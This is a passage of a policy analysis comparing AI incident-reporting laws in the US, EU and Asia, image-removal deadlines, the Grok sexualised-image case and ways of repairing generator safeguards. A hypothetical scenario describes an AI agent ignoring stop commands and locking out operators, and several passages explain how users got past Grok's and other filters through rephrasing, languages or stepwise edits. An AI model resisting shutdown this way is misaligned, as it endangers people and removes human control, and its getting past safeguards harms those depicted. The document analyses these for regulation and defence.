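Neither an injury nor a theft of the model's weights is enough on its own to require a report. If Service A gives a man bad advice about a medicine and he ends up in hospital, its owner does not have to report it to the states, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model. If a thief copied all of Service A's weights, the developer would not have to report an incident until somebody was hurt, and by then the model might be running on computers that nobody can find.

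The definition would also miss many cases in which a model breaks into an external database. Such an intrusion counts only if it causes catastrophic or bodily harm, or if the model deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The state is working on stricter rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor ordered agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations. But agencies cannot rewrite a statutory definition.

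The EU's "serious incident" is much broader. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
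- serious harm to property or the environment.

The man in hospital could therefore be enough. However, the EU requires only two groups to report. Article 55 of the AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who report to the AI Office. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, who report to national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. Article 73 will matter in practice only when the high-risk rules start, in December 2027 at the earliest.

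### When the deadline starts

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois Act | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
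| All three states, if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery of the danger | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU code of practice | Awareness that the model was involved, or probably was | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Article 73 | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Immediately, and within 2, 10 or 15 days of awareness, depending on severity | National market surveillance authority |
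| China's cyber-incident rules | Discovery of an incident above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | Authorities that protect the infrastructure, or the provincial cyberspace office |
| India's CERT-In directions | Noticing the incident or hearing of it | 6 hours | CERT-In, the national cyber-emergency team |

California's trigger is the easiest to postpone. A team that suspects an incident but confirms it three weeks later could argue that it "discovered" the incident only at confirmation. In Illinois, the reporting period starts once the developer knows enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if its managers haven't reached a conclusion.

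The New York State Senate text joins its two triggers for the reporting deadline with "or", and it is safer for a developer to count from whichever comes first. A developer might claim that it can wait for a formal determination, but the regulator would probably reject this because it would make the other trigger pointless.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that under the EU code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is enough to start the two-day reporting limit, even without proof. *Article 73* requires a provider to report immediately once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. On a plain reading, a provider that spends ten of those days tracing the cause has at most five left to report.

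The code also covers the theft of model weights, which the states overlook. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the code includes copying the weights. If someone stole Service A's weights, its owner would have to notify the EU within five days but might never have to file an incident report in California.

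### China, India and South Korea

China and India have shorter deadlines because they use cybersecurity law, which treats the incident as an attack or technical failure that may still be spreading. China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents have been in force since November 2025. They apply when attacks, software defects or other causes harm networks, systems or data beyond certain thresholds, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. A company that doesn't yet know the cause reports what it knows and adds the rest later.

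China's generative AI measures separately require a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report to the authorities, but they do not set a deadline in hours.

Since 2022, India's CERT-In has required incidents to be reported within six hours. Its list of reportable incidents includes attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems, so it would cover the theft of Service A's weights but not a chatbot that worked as designed and gave a user dangerous advice, since that involves no attack.

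South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the systems that use the most computing power to manage risks and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the science ministry, but the Act creates no channel or deadline for reporting an individual AI incident. Companies already report hacking to one Korean agency within 24 hours and leaks of personal data to another within 72. Neither requirement covers harm that a model causes without a hack or a leak, so the government could learn of such harm from a newspaper and then ask the company for its records.

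### A worked timetable for Service A

Suppose a laboratory company uses an agent built on Service A's model to control ventilation at sites in Chicago and Rotterdam. Over a weekend the agent ignores commands to stop, locks the operators out and closes the air vents. Fumes seriously injure six workers. At 09:00 on Monday 6 March 2028, Service A's staff have read enough of the logs to believe that they lost control of the model and that this contributed to the injuries. The same agent is still running at another Chicago site, and Service A's staff think it could hurt more people at any moment.

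| Due by | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March, 09:00 | Warning about the imminent danger | Chicago police, fire service or another suitable authority |
| Thursday 9 March, 09:00 | Incident report | New York's AI office |
| Thursday 9 March, 09:00 | Incident report | Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Tuesday 21 March | Incident report | California Office of Emergency Services |
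| Tuesday 21 March | Initial report under the EU code | AI Office and, where applicable, Dutch authorities |

The warning should go out within minutes, and it doesn't replace the other reports. The 72 hours include nights and weekends, so a developer that forms its belief at 17:00 on a Friday has until 17:00 on Monday. The developer reports to New York and California even though nobody was hurt there, because their laws cover the model wherever the incident takes place, provided the model has the necessary connection to New York.

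If one of the workers dies, the EU reporting deadline shortens from 15 days to ten, so Service A's owner should then aim to report by 16 March. Article 73 would add a duty only if the ventilation agent were a high-risk system, and that duty would normally fall on whoever built the agent.

The first state reports can be very short. The Illinois General Assembly requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Service A could write that on 4 and 5 March its model ignored stop commands and closed the vents at two laboratories, that six people are in hospital, and that it considers this a loss of control causing bodily injury. The state reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident arose from internal use of the model, and Service A would answer that it did not.

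The initial EU report takes more work. Under the code by Samwald and colleagues, it covers these points:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved, and what evidence shows its involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The European Commission has published a template with matching fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

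The duties after the first report also differ. In all three states the developer may, but need not, file an amended report if it learns more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that under the EU code the developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If Service A files on 21 March, the first update is due by 18 April. If it resolves the problem on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. That report adds an analysis of the root cause, including which safeguards failed, and any related near misses.

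One event thus produces reports to at least six authorities in just over two weeks. California and New York could reduce the duplication, because each may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead. Unlike Illinois, they don't require the federal standard to include audits. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal report when they file it.

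### A sexual image made with Service C

Suppose a man uses Service C to turn a photograph of a colleague into a sexual image and posts it on the network. Service C's owner would probably not have to report this under any of the AI incident laws in the EU or the three US states.

The frontier laws don't apply because the generator is not a frontier model, and the image causes no bodily injury. In the EU, the image might well meet the definition of a serious incident, since the ban on such material protects fundamental rights. But Service C's owner is neither a provider of a high-risk system nor, on these facts, the developer of a model with systemic risk. Data-breach law doesn't apply either, because the man supplied the photograph himself and nothing leaked from the company.

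The victim can start a removal deadline by complaining, but no regulator will hear of the image unless she or someone else reports it. A thousand similar complaints in a week could show that a safeguard has failed, but the company would not legally have to disclose that pattern until an authority asked. The result might differ if Service A's chatbot made the same image, because its developer reports to the AI Office within 15 days when its model leads to an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

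US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house, as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. No comparable clearing house receives mandatory reports about sexual images of adults.

### A teenager's self-harm after talking to Service B

Suppose a 15-year-old in California seriously harms himself in March 2028 after weeks of conversations with Service B's companion. This incident also falls outside the state frontier laws. Service B didn't train the model, and the developer that did hasn't lost control of it in the sense the definition seems to intend. If the boy lived in the EU, the code might require the developer to report the serious harm to his health. That duty would begin only once the developer became aware of its model's role, which Service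 B may be the only company to know about.

Under California's SB 1119, Service B has duties to the family but does not have to report the injury to the state. Once Service B knows that the conversations led to the injury, it must notify a parent, if it can and hasn't already done so. The final text on GovBuddy also requires it to keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. Service B must keep these records in a usable, exportable form for at least three years, and may not delete the child's account during that time. If the boy's mother tells Service B on 14 March 2028, it should keep the records until at least March 2031.

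Parents can also ask to see the child's personal information under California's privacy law, within the limits of that law. This could matter a great deal to a family that wants to know what the chatbot said.

SB 1119 requires an operator to keep records only once it notifies a parent of an imminent threat or knows that serious harm has occurred. If the operator responds to a child in crisis only by connecting them to a helpline, and hears nothing more, it does not have to keep the conversation. The child could self-harm that night, and the company might delete the record before the parents thought to ask for it.

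The duty also covers only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. Weeks of messages that encouraged the boy to avoid his friends may not qualify, even though they could explain what happened. Service B should preserve the whole history as soon as it detects a crisis, then restrict which employees can read it.

Families and other outsiders have two complaint channels. In this example, Service B has had to offer a public channel since July 2027 for anyone to report a child-safety incident to the company. The attorney general must open another by January 2028 for complaints about companion chatbots. A teacher who sees worrying messages on a pupil's phone could use both. The statute sets no deadline for answering a complaint, and the first channel leaves the company to investigate itself.

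From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The office will publish the data, but they don't measure how many users were hurt. A high number could mean that a chatbot attracts many distressed users, detects distress well, or sends referrals too readily.

Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill in the Illinois House of Representatives, takes a more direct approach. As introduced, it would create a channel for large chatbot providers and the public to report safety incidents to the attorney general. The bill might still not cover a provider as small as Service B.

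### Warning the police about a user

The 24-hour rule in the three states concerns danger from a critical safety incident. It doesn't require a company to call the police when a user describes a plan to shoot people.

This gap became a political issue in Canada. On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over content about violence. Its staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show credible and imminent planning, and it did not contact the police until after the shooting.

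Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and said all options were open, including legislation. The company then changed its rules. It said it would refer cases more readily, even when a user had not named a target, method or time, and would set up a direct contact with the national police. It also said it would have reported the account under the new rules. But the change was voluntary, and another chatbot company could choose a higher threshold.

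Elsewhere, the law varies. US federal law generally allows a provider to disclose a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. Service C's network is clearly a hosting service, but it is uncertain whether the rule covers a private conversation with Service A's chatbot. China's generative AI measures go furthest, requiring providers to report users who use the service for illegal activities, which can include political speech that other countries protect.

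A duty to warn could save lives, but accurate warnings are hard to produce because attackers are rare. Suppose 60 of Service A's 60 million EU users are planning an attack, and a detection system flags 54 of them, along with one in 10,000 of everyone else. The company would have a list of about 6,054 people, fewer than one in a hundred of whom were planning an attack. Trained reviewers could dismiss most of the users who were writing fiction or were teenagers venting anger, but they would still face difficult judgements based on text alone.

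A sensible reporting duty would apply only after a person had reviewed the conversation and found a credible threat of serious violence. It should not require a named target or date, since the Tumbler Ridge case suggests a company can miss a real danger by waiting for those details. Self-harm needs different treatment, because a police visit can frighten or endanger the person it is meant to help. In 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

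### How many incidents companies have reported

There is no public evidence yet on how well the deadlines work. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, California's page for submitting reports, offers developers and the public a confidential portal but gives no count of reports received. The first official figures under a frontier AI law should come from California, which must produce an annual report from 1 January 2027. New York's reports start a year later, and the first from Illinois is due by January 2029.

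California's attorney general must separately produce anonymised figures on whistleblower reports, also from January 2027. The state could compare these with the figures on companies' own reports. If employees report more dangers than their companies do, the state will have reason to ask what the companies left out.

Unofficial counts rely mainly on journalism. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These totals include deepfakes, accidents and many other events that no reporting law covers. They also miss failures that a company noticed but did not disclose, which mandatory reporting is supposed to reveal.

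An authority that judges companies only by how many reports they file can rate a company as the most helpful even when its reports are of little use. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports of child abuse material during 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found the material in data it had gathered to train AI models. NCMEC said it could do little with these reports because Amazon did not say where the material came from.

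### Lessons from data breaches and aviation

Experience with data breaches suggests that a legal duty to report produces many reports but not a complete record of incidents. The GDPR generally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach. A survey by the law firm DLA Piper found 33,471 notifications in the Netherlands and 27,829 in Germany in the year to January 2025, which is more than five times as many per head in the Netherlands. Dutch companies are unlikely to lose data five times as often, so much of the difference probably comes from reporting habits and how regulators count.

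Short deadlines can also produce too many reports. Four months after the GDPR took effect, the UK's data regulator said it was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that roughly a third did not meet the threshold for reporting. Some companies thought the 72-hour deadline meant 72 working hours. AI laws will probably cause similar over-reporting and confusion at first, although regulators will have far fewer frontier developers to educate.

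Aviation has had more success in getting near misses reported. NASA's confidential reporting system receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others. The US aviation regulator normally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, though this protection excludes accidents and crimes. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database.

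The frontier laws offer no comparable incentive. Except for deception by a model, they mostly require reports after somebody has been hurt, and they do not protect a developer who voluntarily reports a near miss. In Illinois the report goes directly to the attorney general, who can also sue the developer. The European Commission is slightly more reassuring. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, although the law firm says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

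The aviation system would need to be adapted for AI. A pilot can report a mistake without the airline's permission, but an engineer at Service A may be one of only five people who know about an incident, so the company could guess who reported it. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps in such cases. Illinois requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can also report directly to the state.

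### Speed and accuracy

California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reports within 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

Early explanations are often wrong, which is an argument for allowing more time. Service A might blame its model on Thursday for closing the vents, then find a week later that a faulty sensor had sent the model false readings. An authority that acted on the first explanation might order other laboratories to switch off a harmless agent. Staff who spend the first three days writing to regulators also have less time to protect people.

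But developers have to include so little in the state reports that accuracy is a weak reason for waiting 15 days. A developer that reasonably believes an incident has occurred can give the date and a plain description within 72 hours, and say what it doesn't know. A delay could do much more harm if the same model runs in thousands of other buildings. The 24-hour warning covers only dangers that the developer has recognised as imminent, and it may recognise them too late.

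A better rule would combine the Illinois deadline with the EU's mandatory updates. Authorities would learn of an incident early, and the developer would have to correct its first report. Under the current state laws, Service A could file its mistaken explanation on Thursday, discover the sensor fault the next week and never amend the report.

### Confidentiality and public learning

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, with good reason. A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the incident, and companies will probably write more frankly if competitors and claimants' lawyers can't get the reports through a records request.

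Secrecy also prevents other developers from learning from the incident. If Service A's agent ignored stop commands because of a common training method, every company using that method needs to know. The states' annual reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. A statement that two developers lost control of a model in 2028 would alarm readers without helping anybody prevent a third case. If the agency added enough detail to be useful, readers could probably identify the company, because very few companies train frontier models.

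The states can pass reports to other parts of government, but the laws don't provide for sending a technical warning to other developers. New York may be able to fill this gap without new legislation, because its AI office can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including after a critical incident. The office could require a developer to write a short technical account once the immediate danger had passed, remove details that would help an attacker, and release the account even if readers could guess which company wrote it. Competitors could then check their own agents before the same fault injured anyone else.

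## Removing content and repairing the safeguard that failed

Reporting a failure to an authority doesn't remove a harmful image or stop the service from making another. In the earlier example, a man used Service C to turn a photograph of a colleague into a sexual image and posted it on the network. Service C's owner can remove the post to help her, and repair the safeguard that let the request through to protect others. Until the repair is ready, it can also suspend photo editing, which prevents more of these edits but takes the feature away from millions of innocent users.

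Several laws give a company hours or days to remove an image, but very few set a deadline for repairing the safeguard that failed or specify when the company must suspend the feature.

### Removal deadlines

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person depicted or a representative | 48 hours | In force since 19 May 2026 |
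| UK Online Safety Act, as amended | A report from the person depicted or a representative | 48 hours | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| India's IT Rules, intimate images | A complaint from the person depicted or a representative | 2 hours | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| India's IT Rules, other unlawful content | A court order or a reasoned government notice | 3 hours | In force since 20 February 2026 |
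| Australia's Online Safety Act | A removal notice from the eSafety Commissioner | 24 hours, unless the notice allows longer | In force since January 2022 |
| EU Digital Services Act | A notice from anyone | No fixed number of hours | In force in full since February 2024 |

The deadline in each of these laws is an upper limit, and the US and UK rules also require companies to act sooner if they can. India's limits used to be 24 and 36 hours. Two hours leaves little time to review a complaint that arrives overnight in Tamil, so companies will probably let software make most of the decisions.

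The EU requires hosting services to handle notices in a timely and diligent way, and a host that knows about illegal content but doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for setting no fixed deadline and contrast it with the 48-hour limits in the US and UK. The simplest policy for Service C's owner is to apply the 48-hour limit everywhere except India and Australia, and to treat it as the longest a removal should take.

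### What a valid notice contains

The US deadline starts only when the request is valid. According to Latham & Watkins, the request must be in writing and contain:

- a signature, which may be electronic, from the person depicted or a representative
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was not consensual
- contact information.

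The victim doesn't need an account on the platform. Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* (2026) reports that platforms should also give her a tracking number, which she can pass on to the police.

A UK report contains much the same information, plus a declaration that it is true to the best of the sender's knowledge. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that ministers may add requirements, such as particular evidence, but may not change the 48-hour limit. Unlike the American rule, the UK rule requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to meet the deadline, so one late removal is not automatically a violation. A company may leave the image up if it considers that the image isn't intimate or that the sender has no connection with the person shown.

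Platforms in the United States are likely to err towards removal. Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §223a*, a platform risks a penalty for leaving an unlawful image up but is not liable for removing content in good faith, even if the content turns out to be lawful. EFF told Gizmodo that powerful people could use the process to remove lawful speech they dislike. That risk is real because the Act does not penalise false requests. It would be smaller if platforms had to notify the person who posted the item and offer a quick appeal.

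The other common criticism is that the victim still has to find and document the abuse herself. Kaylee Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia University, told Gizmodo that reporting can itself be traumatic.

### Copies, new versions and search results

A US platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, according to Siegel, Xenakis and colleagues (2026), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. The UK duty covers anything the company identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". This difference matters because a cropped or lower-quality copy is no longer an identical file. To catch altered copies, Ofcom recommends that services check uploads against a register of reported images such as StopNCII. In May 2026, Ofcom expected to add this recommendation to its codes of practice in the autumn.

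Neither rule works well against a generator. If the man asks Service C for another picture of his colleague, the new picture isn't a copy of the first, so she has to find it and complain again. The network then has another 48 hours to remove it.

Search results can also outlast the images. Shultz and colleagues found that results for 46 members of the European Parliament remained after the content was gone or could no longer be found. In ten cases, the results pointed to CFAKE, a site that authorities had seized almost four months earlier. The researchers want search engines to drop every result for a domain once authorities seize it, because the GDPR's right to erasure applies to one person and one web address at a time. The UK's 48-hour duty also covers search engines, but someone still has to report each result.

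UK law applies a form of notice and takedown to nudification tools as well. A web host that unknowingly stores somebody else's tool doesn't commit the supply offence, in force since 29 June 2026, if it promptly removes the tool after learning what the tool is.

### Laws that require a repair

The EU ban comes closest to a general repair duty for image generators, because it requires safeguards to correct observed or reported misuse. Deleting the picture of the colleague wouldn't be enough if the same request still produced such an image the next day. But the ban sets no deadline for the correction.

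China's draft measures on generative AI, published in April 2023, would have given providers three months to retrain a model so that it didn't repeat prohibited output. The final text dropped that deadline. It still requires providers to correct the model, but Article 14 requires promptness only for stopping and removing the illegal content. A single deadline would have suited few cases, because three months would have been generous for fixing a filter but tight for extensive retraining.

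If an authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the EU AI Act, Article 79 requires it to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days after the order. If the authority responsible for Service C made such an order on Monday 1 March 2027, the owner would have until 22 March at the latest. The Act doesn't limit how long the authority may investigate before making the order. For general-purpose models, the Commission can separately ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the Act sets no fixed period for this.

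Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission sets deadlines case by case. In December 2025, two years after its investigation began, it fined X over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to propose a remedy for the checkmarks and 90 for the other two matters. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) is dated 16 July 2026, more than seven months after the decision, and the Commission accepted only a plan that day. At this pace, the procedure is useful for changing how a company works but much too slow for a generator that is digitally undressing people today.

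In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures before it has decided whether a company broke the law. This power is probably its best way to suspend a dangerous feature. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* reported that the Commission could use it against X if the company's own remedies were insufficient.

### What happened with Grok

Grok had an account on X that answered users in public. Someone could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and get the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers would see it. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European research group, found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies. Plain requests got past the safeguards without any trick.

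To estimate the scale, AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without selecting for content. A person wore minimal clothing in 53% of them, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed somebody who appeared to be under 18, though not always in minimal clothing.

Two larger estimates covered slightly later periods. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH also took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images made over 11 days, sorted them with the help of an AI tool, and scaled up the results. It estimated about 3 million sexualised images, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

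The 23,000 figure is uncertain, although Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes it as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. It implies about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make the total about a fifth too high or too low. CCDH also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and some of those images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. But even a tenth of the estimate, produced by one feature in less than two weeks, would be a very serious failure.

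### X's restrictions and the retests

X's first measure, on 9 January, was to limit image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Verified users' share of the images rose from 22% before the change to virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics, which concluded that X had kept the capability and made money from restricting it. A paywall makes users easier to identify and reduces the number of images, but it doesn't repair the safeguard that failed.

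On 14 January X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. These figures cover only images the account posted publicly on X. Grok's separate website and app had produced far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 20 January AI Forensics could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals.

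Reuters ran the most informative retest. Nine of its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to alter them, often stating that the person had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month. With so few prompts, a drop of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Rival chatbots refused the same kinds of request, so refusing them was technically feasible at the time.

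The two sets of results are compatible because AI Forensics measured what all users got from the public account, while the reporters privately tested whether a determined person could still succeed. X had mostly closed the public route but left others open. A regulator that checked only the public account might have declared the problem solved.

X had not prepared well for such a failure. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act and found that none of them assessed Grok, although AI Forensics notes that they discussed generative AI in general. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team of that size could hardly have reproduced the failures, repaired them and tested the result in every version of Grok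 within a few days.

### How the authorities responded

| Place | What the authorities did | Outcome or latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| India | On 2 January the IT ministry gave X 72 hours to review Grok and report back, later extended to 7 January | X acknowledged lapses, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to officials |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Both had blocked Grok by 12 January | Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia, conditionally, on 1 February |
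| UK | Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January | Still open, with no findings against X |
| EU | The Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its Grok records until the end of 2026, and opened an investigation on 26 January | Still undecided on 3 December |
| France | Prosecutors began investigating the images on 2 January and searched X's Paris offices in February | No known outcome |
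| California | The attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later | No known outcome |

X responded quickly to India's order, but mostly by removing content. Even if all 3,500 blocked items were Grok images, that would be about one for every 860 sexualised images in CCDH's worldwide estimate. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok until X promised further safeguards. Their blocks may have contributed to the restrictions of 14 January, but so many governments were pressing X that week that nobody can separate the effects. A national block also stops people from using Grok for translation or homework.

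The British investigation shows how much work an official finding takes. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that Grok's developer, xAI, was outside its jurisdiction for this case, which left X as the only target. Ofcom then ran what it called a behavioural audit, in which researchers tested X and Grok from accounts and devices Ofcom controlled.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, setting aside its child-protection duties without making a finding on them. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), explains that some unverified accounts could still open pornography behind age gates. X changed its systems immediately when Ofcom raised this. The fault was in ordinary software that decides who may see a post, which engineers can correct exactly. Ofcom said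 the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that officials would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* adds that they would check whether X had sent them a special risk report before launch. X could lose the case even if it completely repaired the generator, because neither question depends on whether Grok works properly now.

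The case may continue for a long time. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) appeared on 3 December, more than two and a half years after the Meta investigation opened. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools or only vigorous enforcement of existing rules. The ban does extend to Grok's separate website, which AI Forensics says the Digital Services Act did not reach. But a new rule will do little for victims if authorities enforce it just as slowly.

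### Why a generative model is hard to patch

An engineer can't stop an image model from undressing people by correcting a faulty line of code, as they could with a wrong price on a web page. The model's ability to draw a nude body is spread across billions of numerical parameters, which also produce portraits, statues and swimmers. A company can block the output with a safeguard outside the model or change the model itself.

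A filter is the faster option. Staff can block certain wording within an hour, or spend a few days training a classifier to check each finished picture. But users get around filters by rephrasing their requests, switching languages, or making several small edits. Adding a second filter helps less than its success rate suggests, because it tends to miss the same unusual requests as the first. Suppose Service C receives 5,000 requests a day to undress somebody in a picture, and each of two filters would stop 98% of them on its own. If the filters failed independently, only two requests a day would get through both. If the second filter stops only half of what the first one missed, 50 a day get through.

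Retraining can be a more thorough fix, but it takes longer and may damage the model's other abilities. In 2022 Stability AI used a very strict filter to remove sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter also discarded many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew human bodies badly. The company loosened the filter in the next version, two weeks later.

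Google had a similar experience with its chatbot Gemini. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, after the chatbot had drawn historical figures such as German soldiers of the 1940s with implausible ethnicities. A senior executive expected the feature back within weeks, but Google began restoring it only in late August, with a new image model. Few companies have more engineers or computing power, so a law that required every model-level repair within a month would sometimes be impossible to meet.

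Researchers have also tried to erase single concepts, such as nudity, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Minh Pham and colleagues tested several of these techniques and found that they made the concepts harder to generate by prompting but did not remove them. Specially constructed inputs could bring the concepts back without changing the model's parameters.

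When a developer has released a model's weights, even a perfect repair reaches only the people who install it. In 2024 the company Runway deleted its public copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model that hobbyists still used widely. Other people had already saved the files and put them back online. A recall order can stop further official downloads from the developer, but it can't disable copies that people have already downloaded.

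Service B also depends on its supplier for some repairs because it rents its model. If its companion starts encouraging teenagers to skip meals and a filter isn't enough, Service B has to wait for the supplier to fix the model, and the supplier may have thousands of other customers with different priorities. Service B's contract should therefore name someone at the supplier who handles safety faults and state how soon that person must reply.

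### A repair procedure for Service C

Suppose Service C's owner learns on a Monday morning that ten women have complained about sexual images in one weekend. No statute describes exactly what to do, but a careful company could proceed as follows:

1. **Contain the failure.** By Monday afternoon, staff remove the images, add their fingerprints to the blocklist, and switch off edits to photographs of people. Other editing stays available. They save the requests, the model version and the filter's scores, because they will need these to find the cause and an authority may ask for them.
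2. **Reproduce it.** Testers repeat the requests with photographs of adults who have agreed to the test. They discover that the filter checks each edit separately, so a user who shortens a dress in four steps never triggers it. If any of the complaints concerned a child, they would test only whether the filter stops the request, with image generation turned off.
3. **Fix the cause.** Blocking the exact words the users typed would take ten minutes and achieve very little. Instead, engineers make the filter compare the final picture with the original photograph. They also plan a change to the model for its next version.
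4. **Retest on variants.** Testers try other languages, misspellings, different clothes and longer sequences of edits. They repeat the tests in every product that uses the model, since Grok's website remained open after X had restricted the public account. They also check that the new filter still accepts ordinary beach photographs.
5. **Restore the feature gradually and monitor it.** The owner gives editing back to 5% of users, has a person read every related complaint, and decides in advance what would make it switch the feature off again.

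The fourth step needs more attempts than most people expect. If testers try to get past the filter 2,000 times and never succeed, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 0.15%. If users make 5,000 attempts a day, seven or eight could still succeed daily. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one a day would succeed, testers need about 15,000 attempts, all of which fail. Software can make most of these attempts, but the result applies only to the kinds of request the testers included.

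The owner should write down what it found at each step. If the AI Office later asks whether the company corrected the reported misuse, dated test results will be much more persuasive than a statement that it had improved its safeguards.

### Fixed deadlines or reasonable speed

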